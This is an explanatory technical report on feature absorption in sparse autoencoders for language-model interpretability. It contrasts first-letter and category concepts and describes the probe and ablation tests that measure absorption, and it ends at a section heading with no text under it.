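# Testing interpretability measures on word-form and category concepts in language models

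## What is feature absorption, and why does it matter for reading a model?

Feature absorption is a fault in sparse autoencoders, the networks that interpretability researchers train to break a language model's internal state into separate, nameable concepts. Such a network may contain a unit that fires on words beginning with S. With absorption, that unit fails to fire on a few S-words, such as "short", and a unit specific to "short" carries the first-letter information instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues coined the term in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and found the pattern in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly released ones. Anyone who assumes that a word does not begin with S because the S unit did not fire will be wrong about those words.

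### Activations, directions and probes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, the model computes a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token. These vectors are the model's activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. Chanin and colleagues took their activations from the residual stream.

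A single number in the vector rarely has a meaning of its own. Many researchers therefore work from the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. In the simple model from which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, start their survey, an activation is a weighted sum of such directions:

a = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + v₃w₃ + …

Here wᵢ is the direction of concept i and vᵢ measures how strongly the concept is present. On any one token, nearly all the vᵢ are zero. A model can hold more concepts than its vectors have dimensions if the directions overlap a little, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, in which a reading along one direction also picks up some of every overlapping concept that is present. Papers in the field call these concepts "features", which is where the name "feature absorption" comes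 from. The hypothesis may not fit everything. For instance, some models seem to arrange days and months in circles, and researchers still dispute what those circles are made of.

Someone who knows which concept to look for can find its direction with a linear probe. The researcher gathers activations for tokens that have the property and tokens that lack it, then fits a logistic regression, choosing a weight vector and an offset that give the first group positive scores and the second negative scores. The weight vector serves as the concept direction. Its quality depends heavily on the examples. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a probe for politicians. If the negative examples are random tokens, the probe cannot separate "politician" from "person", because few random tokens concern people. Even an accurate probe may read information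 that the model does not use.

Gurnee and colleagues proposed the k-sparse probe, a linear classifier that uses at most k units. They applied it to neurons, and Chanin and colleagues later applied it to autoencoder units. The method fits a probe under a penalty that drives most weights towards zero, keeps the k units with the largest weights, and refits the probe on those alone. With k = 1, it selects the single unit that best tracks the concept.

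Precision and recall measure how well a unit works as a classifier. Precision is the share of its firings that are correct, and recall is the share of true instances on which it fires. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). According to Gurnee and colleagues, high precision with low recall may mean that the unit represents something narrower than the concept being tested, such as French nouns rather than French. Absorption can also produce high precision with low recall, but for a different reason.

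### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe finds only what someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It consists of a large dictionary of units, the latents, usually many more than the activation has dimensions, and training adjusts them until a few active latents suffice to rebuild each activation. Latent i has an encoder vector eᵢ, which decides when it fires, and a decoder vector dᵢ, which it adds to the reconstruction â:

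fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · a + bᵢ)

â = b₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The b's are constant offsets. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a latent with a negative score stays off. In the standard version, training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared distance measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activation. The sum over latents is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight. Implementations often fix the length of every decoder vector at one, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. Without that rule, training could shrink every fᵢ and stretch every dᵢ to match, and the penalty would fall with no gain in sparsity.

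L0 measures sparsity as the average number of latents active on one token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Gradient descent cannot work directly on a count, so the L1 penalty serves as a proxy. Some later designs control L0 differently. TopK SAEs keep only the k largest activations, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent.

Researchers hope that each decoder vector dᵢ will match one of the model's concept directions wᵢ, but the loss has terms only for reconstruction and sparsity. When one concept implies another, the dictionary with the lowest loss may not be the one a human reader would want.

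### Parents, children and the cost of firing twice

Two concepts form a hierarchy when the presence of one implies the presence of the other. The general concept is the parent and the specific one the child. "Short" is a child of "starts with S", and in an example from *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, "pig" is a child of "mammal". The implication runs one way only, since plenty of words begin with S without being "short". (If two concepts always occurred together, no reconstruction objective could reliably separate them without further assumptions.)

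Suppose the activation for "short" contains two concepts, "starts with S" along a direction p and "short" along a direction c, where p and c are orthogonal unit vectors. The activation is p + c. In the ideal dictionary, the parent latent has encoder and decoder p, the child latent has encoder and decoder c, and both fire with strength 1, so L0 = 2 and L1 = 2.

We can merge the two directions by giving the child latent the decoder vector (p + c)/√2, which again has length one, and the encoder vector √2 c. On "short" it fires at √2, about 1.41, and reconstructs p + c by itself. If the parent latent also fired, the reconstruction would contain p twice. Changing the parent's encoder vector to p − c prevents this, because the parent's score is then 1 on an S-word other than "short" and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short".

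| Input | Separate latents: parent, child | Merged latent: parent, child |
|---|---|---|
| An S-word other than "short" (p) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| "short" (p + c) | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Neither concept | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both dictionaries rebuild all three inputs exactly. On "short", though, the merged one needs L0 = 1 and L1 = 1.41.

This is absorption in its simplest form. A concept's main latent is the latent, or small set of latents, that best tracks the concept overall. In absorption, the main latent fails to activate on an instance of the concept, and a more specific latent, called the absorbing latent, supplies the concept's direction instead. Only the encoder of the parent latent has changed, so the latent no longer activates when c is present, though its decoder vector is still p. The child latent still detects only c, but its decoder now writes p as well.

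The merger does not harm reconstruction because the features form a hierarchy, in which "short" never occurs without "starts with S". If it did, the merged latent would add p where it did not belong, making the reconstruction less accurate.

Chanin and colleagues prove a version of the argument that covers every degree of merging. Let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), with p − δc as the parent's encoder and c + δp as the child's decoder. Reconstruction stays exact throughout, and the expected L1 penalty is

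P(both present) × (2 − δ) + P(parent alone)

which falls steadily as δ grows. Their child decoder lengthens along the way, so the cost on a joint input drops from 2 to 1 rather than to 1.41. If one rescales the decoder to length one, the cost becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls all the way from 2 to 1.41. There is a downhill path from the dictionary one would hope for to the absorbing one, in other words, with no barrier between them. Shi and colleagues point out the limit of the proof: it compares members of a single family of solutions, with orthogonal directions, equal strengths and no offsets, so it does not establish that the best dictionary overall absorbs. Whether training actually ends up there is a question for experiment.

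### The toy experiment

Chanin and colleagues ran that experiment on artificial data, where they could choose the true features. They represented four features as random, mutually orthogonal unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 appeared in 25% of inputs and features 1, 2 and 3 in 5% each, always with strength 1. Each input was the sum of whichever features were present. They trained an SAE on 100 million such inputs, with as many latents as features (four) and an L1 weight of 0.00003.

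When the four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly, with one latent per feature and both encoder and decoder aligned to the true direction. The experimenters then made one change, so that feature 1 still appeared in 5% of inputs but only where feature 0 was also present. The latent for feature 0 kept the correct decoder vector but stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present. The latent for feature 1 acquired a decoder vector that mixed both features. Features 2 and 3 remained independent, and the SAE still recovered them perfectly.

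Absorption reduces the L1 only modestly. With feature 1 present in 5% of inputs and feature 0 alone in 20%, separate latents for the pair give an average L1 of 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 = 0.30 per input, while the absorbing arrangement gives 0.05 × 1.41 + 0.20, or about 0.27. The weight on the penalty was also tiny. But both arrangements reconstruct the data perfectly, so even a small penalty can determine which one training produces.

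Real activations are messier than this set-up, and the appendix of the same paper relaxes several of its assumptions. When the strength of the parent feature varied from input to input, the parent latent did not always switch off when both features were present. With both features at strength 1, it fired at 0.22. With the parent at 0.90 it fired at 0.12, and with the parent at 0.75 it did not fire. A merged latent adds its two directions in a fixed ratio, so the parent latent fires weakly to make up the difference when the parent feature is stronger than that ratio provides. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. It also appeared when the child occurred with the parent 95% of the time and alone otherwise. On inputs with both features, the parent latent then fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00.

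Absorption does not require an L1 penalty either. In a larger toy model with twelve features, a variant of the TopK design showed the same pattern without any L1 term. Such an SAE can use only a limited number of active latents, and each one that absorption frees can help reconstruct something else. So absorption seems to come from pressure towards sparsity in general, and enforcing sparsity in a different way is unlikely to prevent it.

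### Splitting, hedging and a second use of the word

In feature splitting, a concept that has a single latent in a small SAE divides among several recognisable latents in a larger one. This differs from absorption, although both break the one-to-one match between concepts and latents. Chanin and colleagues found an example of splitting in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models: one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". A k-sparse probe for the letter performs much better when k goes from 1 to 2, because the second latent covers the cases that the first leaves out. Such splitting isn't a problem, since both latents are still about the letter L and a reader can find them both.

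*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) distinguishes feature splitting from absorption by the sets of tokens on which latents fire. After a split, the new latents together cover the old broad latent's tokens, with almost no overlap between them. Under absorption, the parent latent fails to fire on some of its child's tokens. *Tree SAE* (2026) calls these failures "blind spots" and distinguishes them from a pattern in which the SAE learns one latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". That pattern involves no parent or child, because red and triangle are independent.

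Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trace feature hedging to a different cause, an SAE too narrow to give each of two correlated features its own latent. They trained an SAE with one latent on two features, a parent present in 25% of inputs and a child present in a fifth of those inputs. The latent mixed some of the child in with the parent, at about a quarter of the parent's share, in both the encoder and decoder.

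A short calculation shows why, using a single unit vector as both encoder and decoder and no offsets. If the vector points along the parent, the SAE misses the child in the 5% of inputs that contain it, for an average squared error of 0.05. Tilting the vector towards the child slightly increases the error on inputs with only the parent, but reduces the error on inputs with both by more. The best tilt makes the child component 0.24 times the parent component, close to the experimental result, and lowers the average squared error to 0.038.

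Hedging comes from the reconstruction term, while absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity. Hedging can occur whenever features are correlated, but absorption needs a hierarchy or something close to it. In a hierarchy, hedging adds a component of the child feature to the parent's encoder, and absorption subtracts one. Changing the SAE's width doesn't solve both problems, because wider SAEs absorb more and narrower ones hedge more. In SAEs that Chanin and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, some hedging remained even at the largest width they tried, 65,536 latents.

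*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" in a different sense from *A is for Absorption*. It applies the word to a dictionary that keeps one shared direction for fruit and drops the separate latents for apple, banana and pear. In *A is for Absorption*, the child concepts have their own latents, and the parent's latent has gaps. Because the two patterns need different tests, this report calls the first "parent-only coding" and uses "absorption" only for gaps like those in the toy experiment.

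### What a gap costs

The parent latent in the toy experiment scores well as a detector. It never fires when its feature is absent, so its precision is 100%. It fires on 20% of inputs, while its feature is present in 25%, so its recall is 80% and its F1 score is 0.89. But its misses are systematic. It fails on every input that contains feature 1, so it is useless to anyone interested in those inputs.

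Such gaps are easy to overlook because researchers usually name a latent by looking at the inputs on which it fires most strongly, and those inputs can all fit the name even if the latent doesn't fire on other instances of the concept. *SAEBench* gives the example of a "starts with S" latent that activates on 95% of S-tokens and fails on an arbitrary 5%. For first letters, a researcher can find the exceptions by checking the whole vocabulary, as Chanin and colleagues did for the word "short" in Gemma-2-2B. They worry more about latents for bias or deceptive behaviour, where a user would want confidence that the latent covers every case but has no complete list of cases to check it against. Absorption also makes it harder to trace how a model reaches an answer. If one latent represents "starts with S" for most words and word-specific latents represent it for the exceptions, an account of how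 the model spells needs many more latents than it first appears to.

When absorption silences a concept's latent, the model still represents the concept. In the toy example, the reconstruction of "short" contains the S direction in full, and a probe along p would detect it. Only the parent latent's label is misleading. Absorption is hard to measure in a real model because a silent latent has more than one possible explanation. The SAE may have moved the concept's direction into another latent, or the model may not represent the concept on that token. In the toy experiment, the experimenters put the features in, so they could check. In a trained model, they need an outside reference, normally a probe, and evidence that some other active latent carries the direction the probe found. Work on absorption began with first letters partly because a word's spelling determines the correct label and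 experimenters can prompt the model for it directly.

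## How do word-form concepts differ from category concepts inside a model?

In the toy experiment's terms, the word "dog" has two parents, "starts with D" and "animal", because its presence implies both. An SAE could absorb either parent into a latent for "dog". But a test for absorption that uses spelling to identify words that start with D may have no comparable way to identify words that name animals, because that depends on meaning.

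Here, a lexical concept is a property of a word's written form, such as its first or last letter, capitalisation or suffix. A reader could check it without knowing what the word means. A taxonomic concept is a category in an is-a hierarchy, such as "fruit", which includes "apple" and "pear". Putting "the word" in front of an example helps to tell the two apart, because the word "dog" starts with D but is not an animal.

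Linguists often use "lexical concept" for the meaning a word expresses, which is nearly the opposite of a word-form concept. WordNet adds to the confusion because George Miller presented it in 1995 as a "lexical database" for English, although it is a taxonomy of word senses. It groups synonyms into sets called synsets and arranges these by is-a relations, so experiments that take their concepts from WordNet test taxonomic concepts.

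A formal definition of hierarchy can cover both word-form and category concepts. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) associate each concept with the set of tokens that have it, and call one concept subordinate to another if its set lies inside the other's. "Dog" is then subordinate to both "starts with D" and "animal". Neither of these parent concepts is subordinate to the other, since "desk" starts with D but isn't an animal, and "cat" is an animal but doesn't start with D.

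A letter latent and a category latent can both fail to fire on the same token. Suppose the activation for "dog" is the sum of three orthogonal unit vectors, for its first letter, its category and the word itself. Three separate latents have a total L1 of 3, while one latent that writes all three directions fires at √3, about 1.73. If an SAE learns that combined latent, neither the D latent nor the animal latent fires on "dog".

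### What a test can take for granted

| | "Starts with D" | "Animal" |
|---|---|---|
| What settles the label | The spelling | A judgement about one sense of the word |
| Children | Thousands of words | A few broad groups, each with children of its own |
| Depth | Letter and word, with longer beginnings such as "do-" in between | Many levels, more in some branches than in others |
| Effect of context on the label | None | Can change it |
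| Words of several tokens | The first token settles it | Often needs the whole name |
| Right answers to a direct question | One out of 26 | Several at once |

Labelling words by category takes more work than labelling them by spelling, and the labels are noisier. For each WordNet synset, Park and colleagues collected every word listed anywhere below it and added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept the synsets with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. Because the procedure collects words, it includes each word under all its senses. WordNet lists "dog" as a frankfurter and as a metal support for firewood, so "dog" is included among the foods and the artefacts as well as the animals.

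A search for absorption starts from tokens on which the concept's latent should have fired but didn't, so it depends on correct labels. An "animal" latent that doesn't fire on "dog" in a sentence about hot dogs is behaving correctly, but a label based on the word alone counts this as a miss. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, avoided the problem by keeping only words with a single sense among their candidates. WordNet gives some concepts more than one parent, so they also had to turn it into a tree, and they chose the parents that made the tree deepest. Both choices are reasonable, but the resulting set of words is tidier than the vocabulary of ordinary text.

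Even a word with one sense may be a poor example of its category. A tomato is a fruit to a botanist and a vegetable to a cook, and few people would name a sponge if asked for an animal. WordNet often uses specialist categories. Its groups directly under "animal" include "chordate" and "invertebrate", which Park and colleagues found too unintuitive for their illustrations. They instead had ChatGPT-4 list mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians and insects, and checked the lists by hand. If a model has no clear direction for "chordate", the lack of a latent for it in an SAE is not a fault in the SAE.

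The shape of the hierarchy affects where to look for an absorbing latent. By Chanin and colleagues' formula, absorption reduces the L1 penalty most when the child concept is frequent. The thousands of words under a letter are each fairly rare, but a category has common children such as "mammal". A "mammal" latent that absorbed "animal" would keep the "animal" latent from firing across the whole mammal branch. The animal direction on "dog" might then come from a latent for mammals, for dogs or for one breed. A test that checks only for absorbing latents specific to one word, as in the case of "short", could miss the broader ones.

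A model asked for the first letter of "dog" has one correct answer, so an experimenter can compare the score of D with the scores of the 25 wrong letters. "A dog is a kind of" has several good continuations, including "animal", "mammal" and "pet". If switching off a latent moves probability from "animal" to "pet", the model's answer changes but is still correct. When a name spans several tokens, the experimenter also has to choose the token at which to read the category. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), by Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, gives the example of Babe Ruth, who was a baseball player. The token "Babe" is enough to determine the first letter of the name, but not to identify a baseball player.

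### The geometry of categories

Park and colleagues worked out how a model would have to arrange categories if each had a vector that controlled it cleanly. Their account concerns the last step of a language model, which turns the final activation into probabilities for the next token. Every token y has an unembedding vector γ(y), and the model favours the tokens whose vectors have the largest dot products with the activation. Before measuring angles, Park and colleagues whiten these vectors. They subtract the average and rescale so that the vectors vary equally in every direction:

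g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) · (γ(y) − E[γ])

Park and colleagues define the vector for "animal", ℓ(animal), by the effect of adding it to the activation. Animal words must become more likely, unrelated concepts must keep their probabilities, and the odds of a mammal word against a bird word must not change. This last condition requires every animal word to have the same dot product with ℓ(animal), since otherwise adding the vector would favour "dog" over "cat". Words for other things have a dot product of zero. Park and colleagues expect a trained model to meet these conditions only roughly, with the dot products scattered somewhat around both values.

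Under the exact conditions they prove that

ℓ(animal) ⊥ ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)

ℓ(animal) ⊥ ℓ(bird) − ℓ(mammal)

and that the contrast between plants and animals is orthogonal to the contrast between mammals and birds. The vectors for "mammal" and "animal" are not orthogonal to each other. The mammal vector consists of the animal vector plus a part at right angles to it, a parent-plus-residual pattern that decoder-based measures can look for. Park and colleagues warn that SAE latents for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" would therefore point in similar directions and be hard to separate. They suggest that latents for "animal" and for the difference between "mammal" and "animal" would separate cleanly and be just as easy to interpret.

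If their suggestion is right, a "mammal" latent whose decoder matches the full mammal vector writes the animal direction whether or not the "animal" latent also fires. Establishing absorption therefore requires showing that the parent "animal" latent did not fire, as well as finding the animal direction in the "mammal" latent's decoder.

Park and colleagues ran their main tests on Gemma-2B and found largely similar results on LLaMA-3-8B. They estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it. On the scale they used, members of the concept should in theory score 1 and all other words 0. The held-out words scored near 1 and random words near 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored about 0.

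They also checked how adding a vector would change the relative odds of different words. The vector from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average. It changed the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words by only −0.06 on average, but with a standard deviation of 1.2 across pairs of words. So the vector barely changed the overall balance between reptile and mammal words, but it still raised the odds of some individual words relative to others.

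### How much of the geometry is specific to meaning?

To test orthogonality, Park and colleagues computed the cosine between each parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors. The cosine was close to zero across the noun hierarchy, but far from zero when they replaced the parent with a random concept. That control is easy to pass, because subtracting an unrelated vector from the child leaves a difference that points away from the subtracted vector. If the child and the unrelated vector are orthogonal and equal in length, the cosine between the unrelated vector and the difference is −0.71.

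Shuffling the unembeddings was more revealing, because it removed all meaning and the cosine still stayed near zero. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, explains this with an example. Suppose tokens a, b and c have orthogonal unit vectors, all three are called "bleggs", and a alone is called a "lant". With the length that Park and colleagues prescribe, the vector for "blegg" is the average (a + b + c)/3 and the vector for "lant" is a. The dot product of "blegg" with "lant" is 1/3, and so is the dot product of "blegg" with itself, so the difference between "lant" and "blegg" is exactly orthogonal to "blegg". (The critique uses the plain sum a + b + c, for which this fails.) Both categories are nonsense, but the result holds because the lants are a subset of the bleggs.

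To break the subset relation, Park and colleagues re-estimated each vector from its own independent 70% sample of words. The cosine stayed near zero with the real unembeddings but dropped to about −0.2 with the shuffled ones. A rough calculation accounts for the drop. If the shuffled vectors are orthogonal and the parent has twice as many words as the child, then 30% of the child's sampled words are missing from the parent's sample, and the cosine is −0.3/√1.6, or about −0.24. The real vectors don't show this drop because the missing words point the same way as the sampled ones. The control is good evidence that the words of a category share a direction. Given that shared direction, the orthogonality follows mostly from one set of words being a subset of the other.

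The critics go further and call the orthogonality a trivial effect of whitening and high dimension. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, the width of Gemma-2B, the cosine between two random vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.02. The critics repeated the plots with categories of randomly chosen objects and with an untrained, random unembedding matrix, and got much the same picture. They also found that words for joy scattered around zero along the "sadness" vector, where one would expect opposites to be negative. They were responding to an earlier workshop version of the paper, and the held-out test in the published version answers part of their objection, since there is no reason to expect unseen members of a random category to project near 1. But they are right that a plot of perpendicular concepts, taken alone, is weak evidence of what a model has learned.

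Nava and Wyart accept the geometry but question the explanation. They measured how much more often two words appear near each other than chance would predict, and found that this excess falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between the words in WordNet. In their fitted curve, 1.967 × e^(−1.235d), each extra step leaves about 29% of the previous value. They used only such a curve to derive the word vectors that word2vec, an older and much simpler learning method, should produce. For organisms, the leading components depend first on depth in the hierarchy, then separate plants from animals, and then separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Nava and Wyart found this order in real word2vec vectors and in the unembeddings of Gemma 2B. Vectors built only from the fitted curve also gave cosines close to, but not exactly, zero in Park and colleagues' test.

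So a model can show this pattern without any special machinery for hierarchies, as long as words for related things turn up in the same texts. This means a probe trained for "animal" may respond partly to words that often appear alongside animals, such as "leash" and "zoo". Such words belong among the negative examples, for the same reason that Gurnee and colleagues' probe for politicians needed examples of other people.

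Words that start with the same letter, such as "dog", "desk" and "democracy", need not share a subject, so the co-occurrence account gives little reason to expect a direction for D. The model has to learn spelling in some other way, such as from texts that spell words out. If a D direction did have the properties that Park and colleagues require, their theorem would apply to it too, because the proof concerns sets of tokens, not meanings. However, their experiments covered only WordNet nouns and verbs.

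Those experiments also don't show how models represent categories in the layers where researchers usually train SAEs. The whitening step works only at the final layer, and Park and colleagues leave the geometry of the inner layers as an open question. At the output, the animal vector makes an animal word more likely to come next. An SAE on an earlier layer instead reads the activation at "dog" itself, after the model has processed the word. Sakata and colleagues studied hierarchies in these intermediate layers, including names that span several tokens.

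### What each SAE design presupposes

An SAE might find only letters or only categories even if the model represents both equally well. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that an SAE's encoder limits the shape of the region in which a latent can fire. A latent can stand for a single concept only if that concept's activations fill a region whose shape the encoder allows.

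In a ReLU SAE, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, a region called a half-space. JumpReLU shifts the boundary but keeps it flat. Both designs therefore rely on a flat boundary being able to separate each concept from all the others. The number of active latents can vary from token to token, so both designs can handle concepts that take up different numbers of dimensions.

In a TopK SAE, the latents compete for k places, so the region of activation space where a latent is active depends on the other latents' scores. Hindupur and colleagues describe this region as a union of high-dimensional pyramids and conclude that TopK tells concepts apart by angle. It can therefore handle some arrangements of concepts that no flat boundary can separate. But using the same k on every token amounts to assuming that all concepts need the same number of dimensions. They contrast truth, which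 may need only one dimension, with the circle of weekdays, which needs two. In their experiments, on data ranging from synthetic to real activations, SAEs missed concepts that didn't fit the SAEs' assumptions. They designed a new SAE, SpaDE, to handle both concepts that no flat boundary can separate and concepts that need different numbers of dimensions.

They also list hierarchical categories among the concepts that a flat boundary may fail to separate, and cite Park and colleagues. That example is debatable, because in Park and colleagues' tests held-out members projected near 1 and random words near 0 along a single vector, which is what a flat boundary needs. The depth of the hierarchy seems more likely to cause trouble. For the word "dog", an SAE with clean latents would need one latent for its first letter but several for its category, such as "animal", "mammal" and "dog". In a TopK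 SAE, each of these latents takes one of the k places, so merging two of them frees a place. If an SAE shows more absorption for categories than for letters, its design may be part of the reason, and the comparison needs repeating on an SAE of another design.

### Suffixes, capitals and parts of speech

Some concepts belong to both kinds or to neither. The ending "-er" is a word-form concept because it depends only on spelling. In "teacher" and "baker" it also marks a person by their work, but it doesn't in "river" or "butter". If most of the positive training examples are words like "teacher", a probe for "-er" may learn to detect occupations instead. Adding words like "river" to the positive examples and words like "pilot" to the negative ones would help distinguish the ending from the occupation meaning.

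Capitalisation has the same problem, but worse. A token's spelling determines whether it has a capital, but in English a capital also signals a name or the start of a sentence. In the middle of a sentence, "Apple" more often means the company than the fruit. A latent that fires on capitalised tokens might track the letter shape, names or sentence openings, and its strongest examples may not show which. Capitalisation can also make category labels ambiguous. Park and colleagues added capitalised forms to their category lists, so "Apple" counts there as a word for fruit.

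Part of speech fits neither definition. It is a property of the word "dog" rather than of dogs, and it has a short, closed list of possible answers, as first letters do. But it also depends on context, as categories do. "Dog" is usually a noun but is a verb in "to dog someone's footsteps", so spelling alone doesn't determine the answer. A test designed for first letters would work with the same answer format, but its labels would no longer be perfect.

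### When one latent predicts another

Latents can also be nested without representing nested categories. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs at seven points during the training of two small models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. In Pythia-160M, they identified 51 latents that stayed stable through most of training. They linked latent A to latent B when A also fired on a large enough share of the tokens where B fired, and the two fired together more than twice as often as expected by chance.

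A link between two latents could reflect a taxonomy, as with "dog" inside "animal". Or the first latent might mark contexts in which the second tends to fire, which Stecher and colleagues call predictive. They compared the eight tokens that activated each latent most strongly, and classed the link as taxonomic if the two lists shared at least four tokens and as predictive otherwise. Of the 916 links in the network around the 51 stable latents, 99.6% were predictive, leaving about four taxonomic ones. On average, the lists shared less than half a token out of eight. For example, a latent for sentence openers such as "Although", "Despite" and "However" sat above another whose strongest tokens included a slash, "younger" and "videos".

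However, the criterion is too strict to show that taxonomies are rare. The strongest tokens for an "animal" latent might be "animal", "animals" and "creature", while those for a "dog" latent might be "dog", "dogs" and "puppy". These lists share no tokens, so the link would count as predictive even though every dog is an animal. The same could happen with "starts with D" and "dog", because the eight strongest D-words out of thousands need not include "dog". Outside the network of stable latents, 95.2% of 3,409 links also counted as predictive, so nearly any link gets that label.

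Stecher and colleagues also describe the predictive links as "non-absorbed", but this does not follow. Absorption stops the parent latent from firing on the child's tokens, which makes the two lists less alike. When absorption is complete, the two latents never fire together, and the method draws no link between them.

Predictive nesting may lead to absorption. Training favors merging two latents when one concept occurs only where another does, whatever the reason, and in Chanin and colleagues' toy model partial absorption still occurred when there were a few exceptions. A latent for sentence openers could therefore develop gaps in the same way as a latent for animals. A test that takes all its parent–child pairs from WordNet or the alphabet would miss the gaps in the sentence-opener latent.

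## How do directional and ablation tests find the latent that absorbs a concept?

A test for absorption first finds the tokens that a concept's main latent misses, then checks whether another latent supplied the concept's direction on them. Chanin and colleagues check this by switching latents off one at a time and measuring how much the model's answer changes. The absorption score in *SAEBench* instead measures how much each latent contributes along a probe direction. Both tests use the first-letter task and begin in nearly the same way.

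### The shared start

The test words are the tokens in the model's vocabulary made up only of English letters, with or without a leading space. Chanin and colleagues ask about each word at the end of a prompt that teaches the task by example. For "dog", the prompt gives T as the first letter of "tartan" and M as the first letter of "mirth", then stops where the model should answer D. They read the activation at the token "dog", not at the end of the prompt, where the answer appears. They train on 80% of the words and test on the other 20%.

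For each letter, they first train a linear probe, whose weight vector, scaled to length one, serves as the concept direction p.

The experimenters then look for the letter's main latents with a k-sparse probe. The latent selected at k = 1 is always a main latent. They raise k one step at a time and add the next latent if it improves the F1 score by more than 0.03. This rule keeps ordinary feature splitting from being counted as absorption. When lowercase and capital L have separate latents, the second latent adds about 0.08 to the F1 score and each later one adds less than 0.01. Without the rule, every word with a capital L would look like a miss, and the capital-L latent would look like an absorber. According to Chanin and colleagues, any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 separates splitting from absorption well.

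A quicker way to choose a single main latent is to take the one whose encoder vector has the highest cosine similarity with the probe. This gave nearly identical results for first letters because most letters have one or two latents that clearly stand out.

The last shared step is to collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but the main latents miss. Tokens that the probe misclassifies are left out because it isn't fair to expect the SAE to detect a letter that the probe can't find in the activation. The two tests define a miss slightly differently. Chanin and colleagues count a token as missed only if no main latent fires, while *SAEBench* also counts tokens on which the main latents fire too weakly to account for the whole concept direction.

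### The ablation measure

Switching a latent off is called ablation. To measure its effect, Chanin and colleagues need a number for how strongly the model favours the right letter. They use the model's logits, the raw scores that it turns into probabilities:

m = logit of the correct letter − average logit of the other 25 letters

The ablation test inserts the SAE into the model and adds back the SAE's error, the part of the activation it fails to rebuild, so the model's output doesn't change. Setting latent i to zero then subtracts fᵢdᵢ from the activation, where fᵢ is the latent's strength on this token and dᵢ is its decoder vector. The ablation effect is the resulting drop in m. A latent that isn't active on the token has no effect, so only a few dozen candidates remain in a typical SAE.

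Running the model again for every candidate on every token would still be slow, so the measure estimates the effects with integrated gradients. A gradient tells how fast m changes when a latent's activation changes slightly. The method takes gradients at several points between a baseline, here zero, and the actual activation, and averages them:

estimated effect of latent i = fᵢ × average of ∂m/∂fᵢ along the path

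A single gradient would be cheaper, but the slope at the latent's actual strength need not hold all the way down to zero.

Chanin and colleagues count a token as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect meets two conditions. Its cosine with the probe must be above 0.025, and its effect must be at least 1.0 larger than that of the runner-up. The absorption rate for a letter is

number of absorptions / number of the letter's tokens that the probe classifies correctly

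When a letter has more than 200 misses, they test a random 200 and estimate the total. Suppose the probe gets 2,000 S-words right and the main latents miss 500 of them. If 80 of the 200 sampled misses meet both conditions, the estimate is 200 absorptions, or 10% of the 2,000 words. The other 300 misses don't count as absorption, whatever caused them.

The cosine threshold is a weak test by itself. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02 in size, and roughly one random direction in nine would pass the 0.025 test. Chanin and colleagues describe the threshold as a quick filter to avoid running ablations on obviously unrelated latents. They report that most absorbing latents have cosines between 0.05 and 0.15, and that nearly any threshold between 0 and 0.05 would do. The required lead of 1.0 is much stricter, though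 they expect that any value from 0.5 to 3.0 would also work. When they subtracted the highest wrong logit instead of the average, the curve for layers 0 to 3 was nearly identical, with slightly higher rates.

With these settings, the absorption rate in the Gemma Scope SAEs was higher in wider SAEs and in those with lower L0. It showed no obvious pattern across layers, and which SAEs absorbed a letter varied widely from letter to letter. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in SAEs they trained on the first eight layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

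They think the rate is probably an underestimate. If two latents absorb the concept together and each lowers m by 3, neither has a lead and the token doesn't count. A token also doesn't count if the main latent still fires weakly on it, as in the partial absorption of their toy experiments. They accepted these omissions because they wanted to establish that absorption happens, and the clearest cases were enough for that.

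The measure could also count absorption where there is none. A latent for one word may carry the word's meaning, grammar and other facts along with its first letter. If such a latent has a cosine of 0.03 with the probe and a large ablation effect, the effect might come from another part of its decoder vector. The rate does not rule this out, but Chanin and colleagues did check for it in the example that led them to define the measure.

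### The case of "short"

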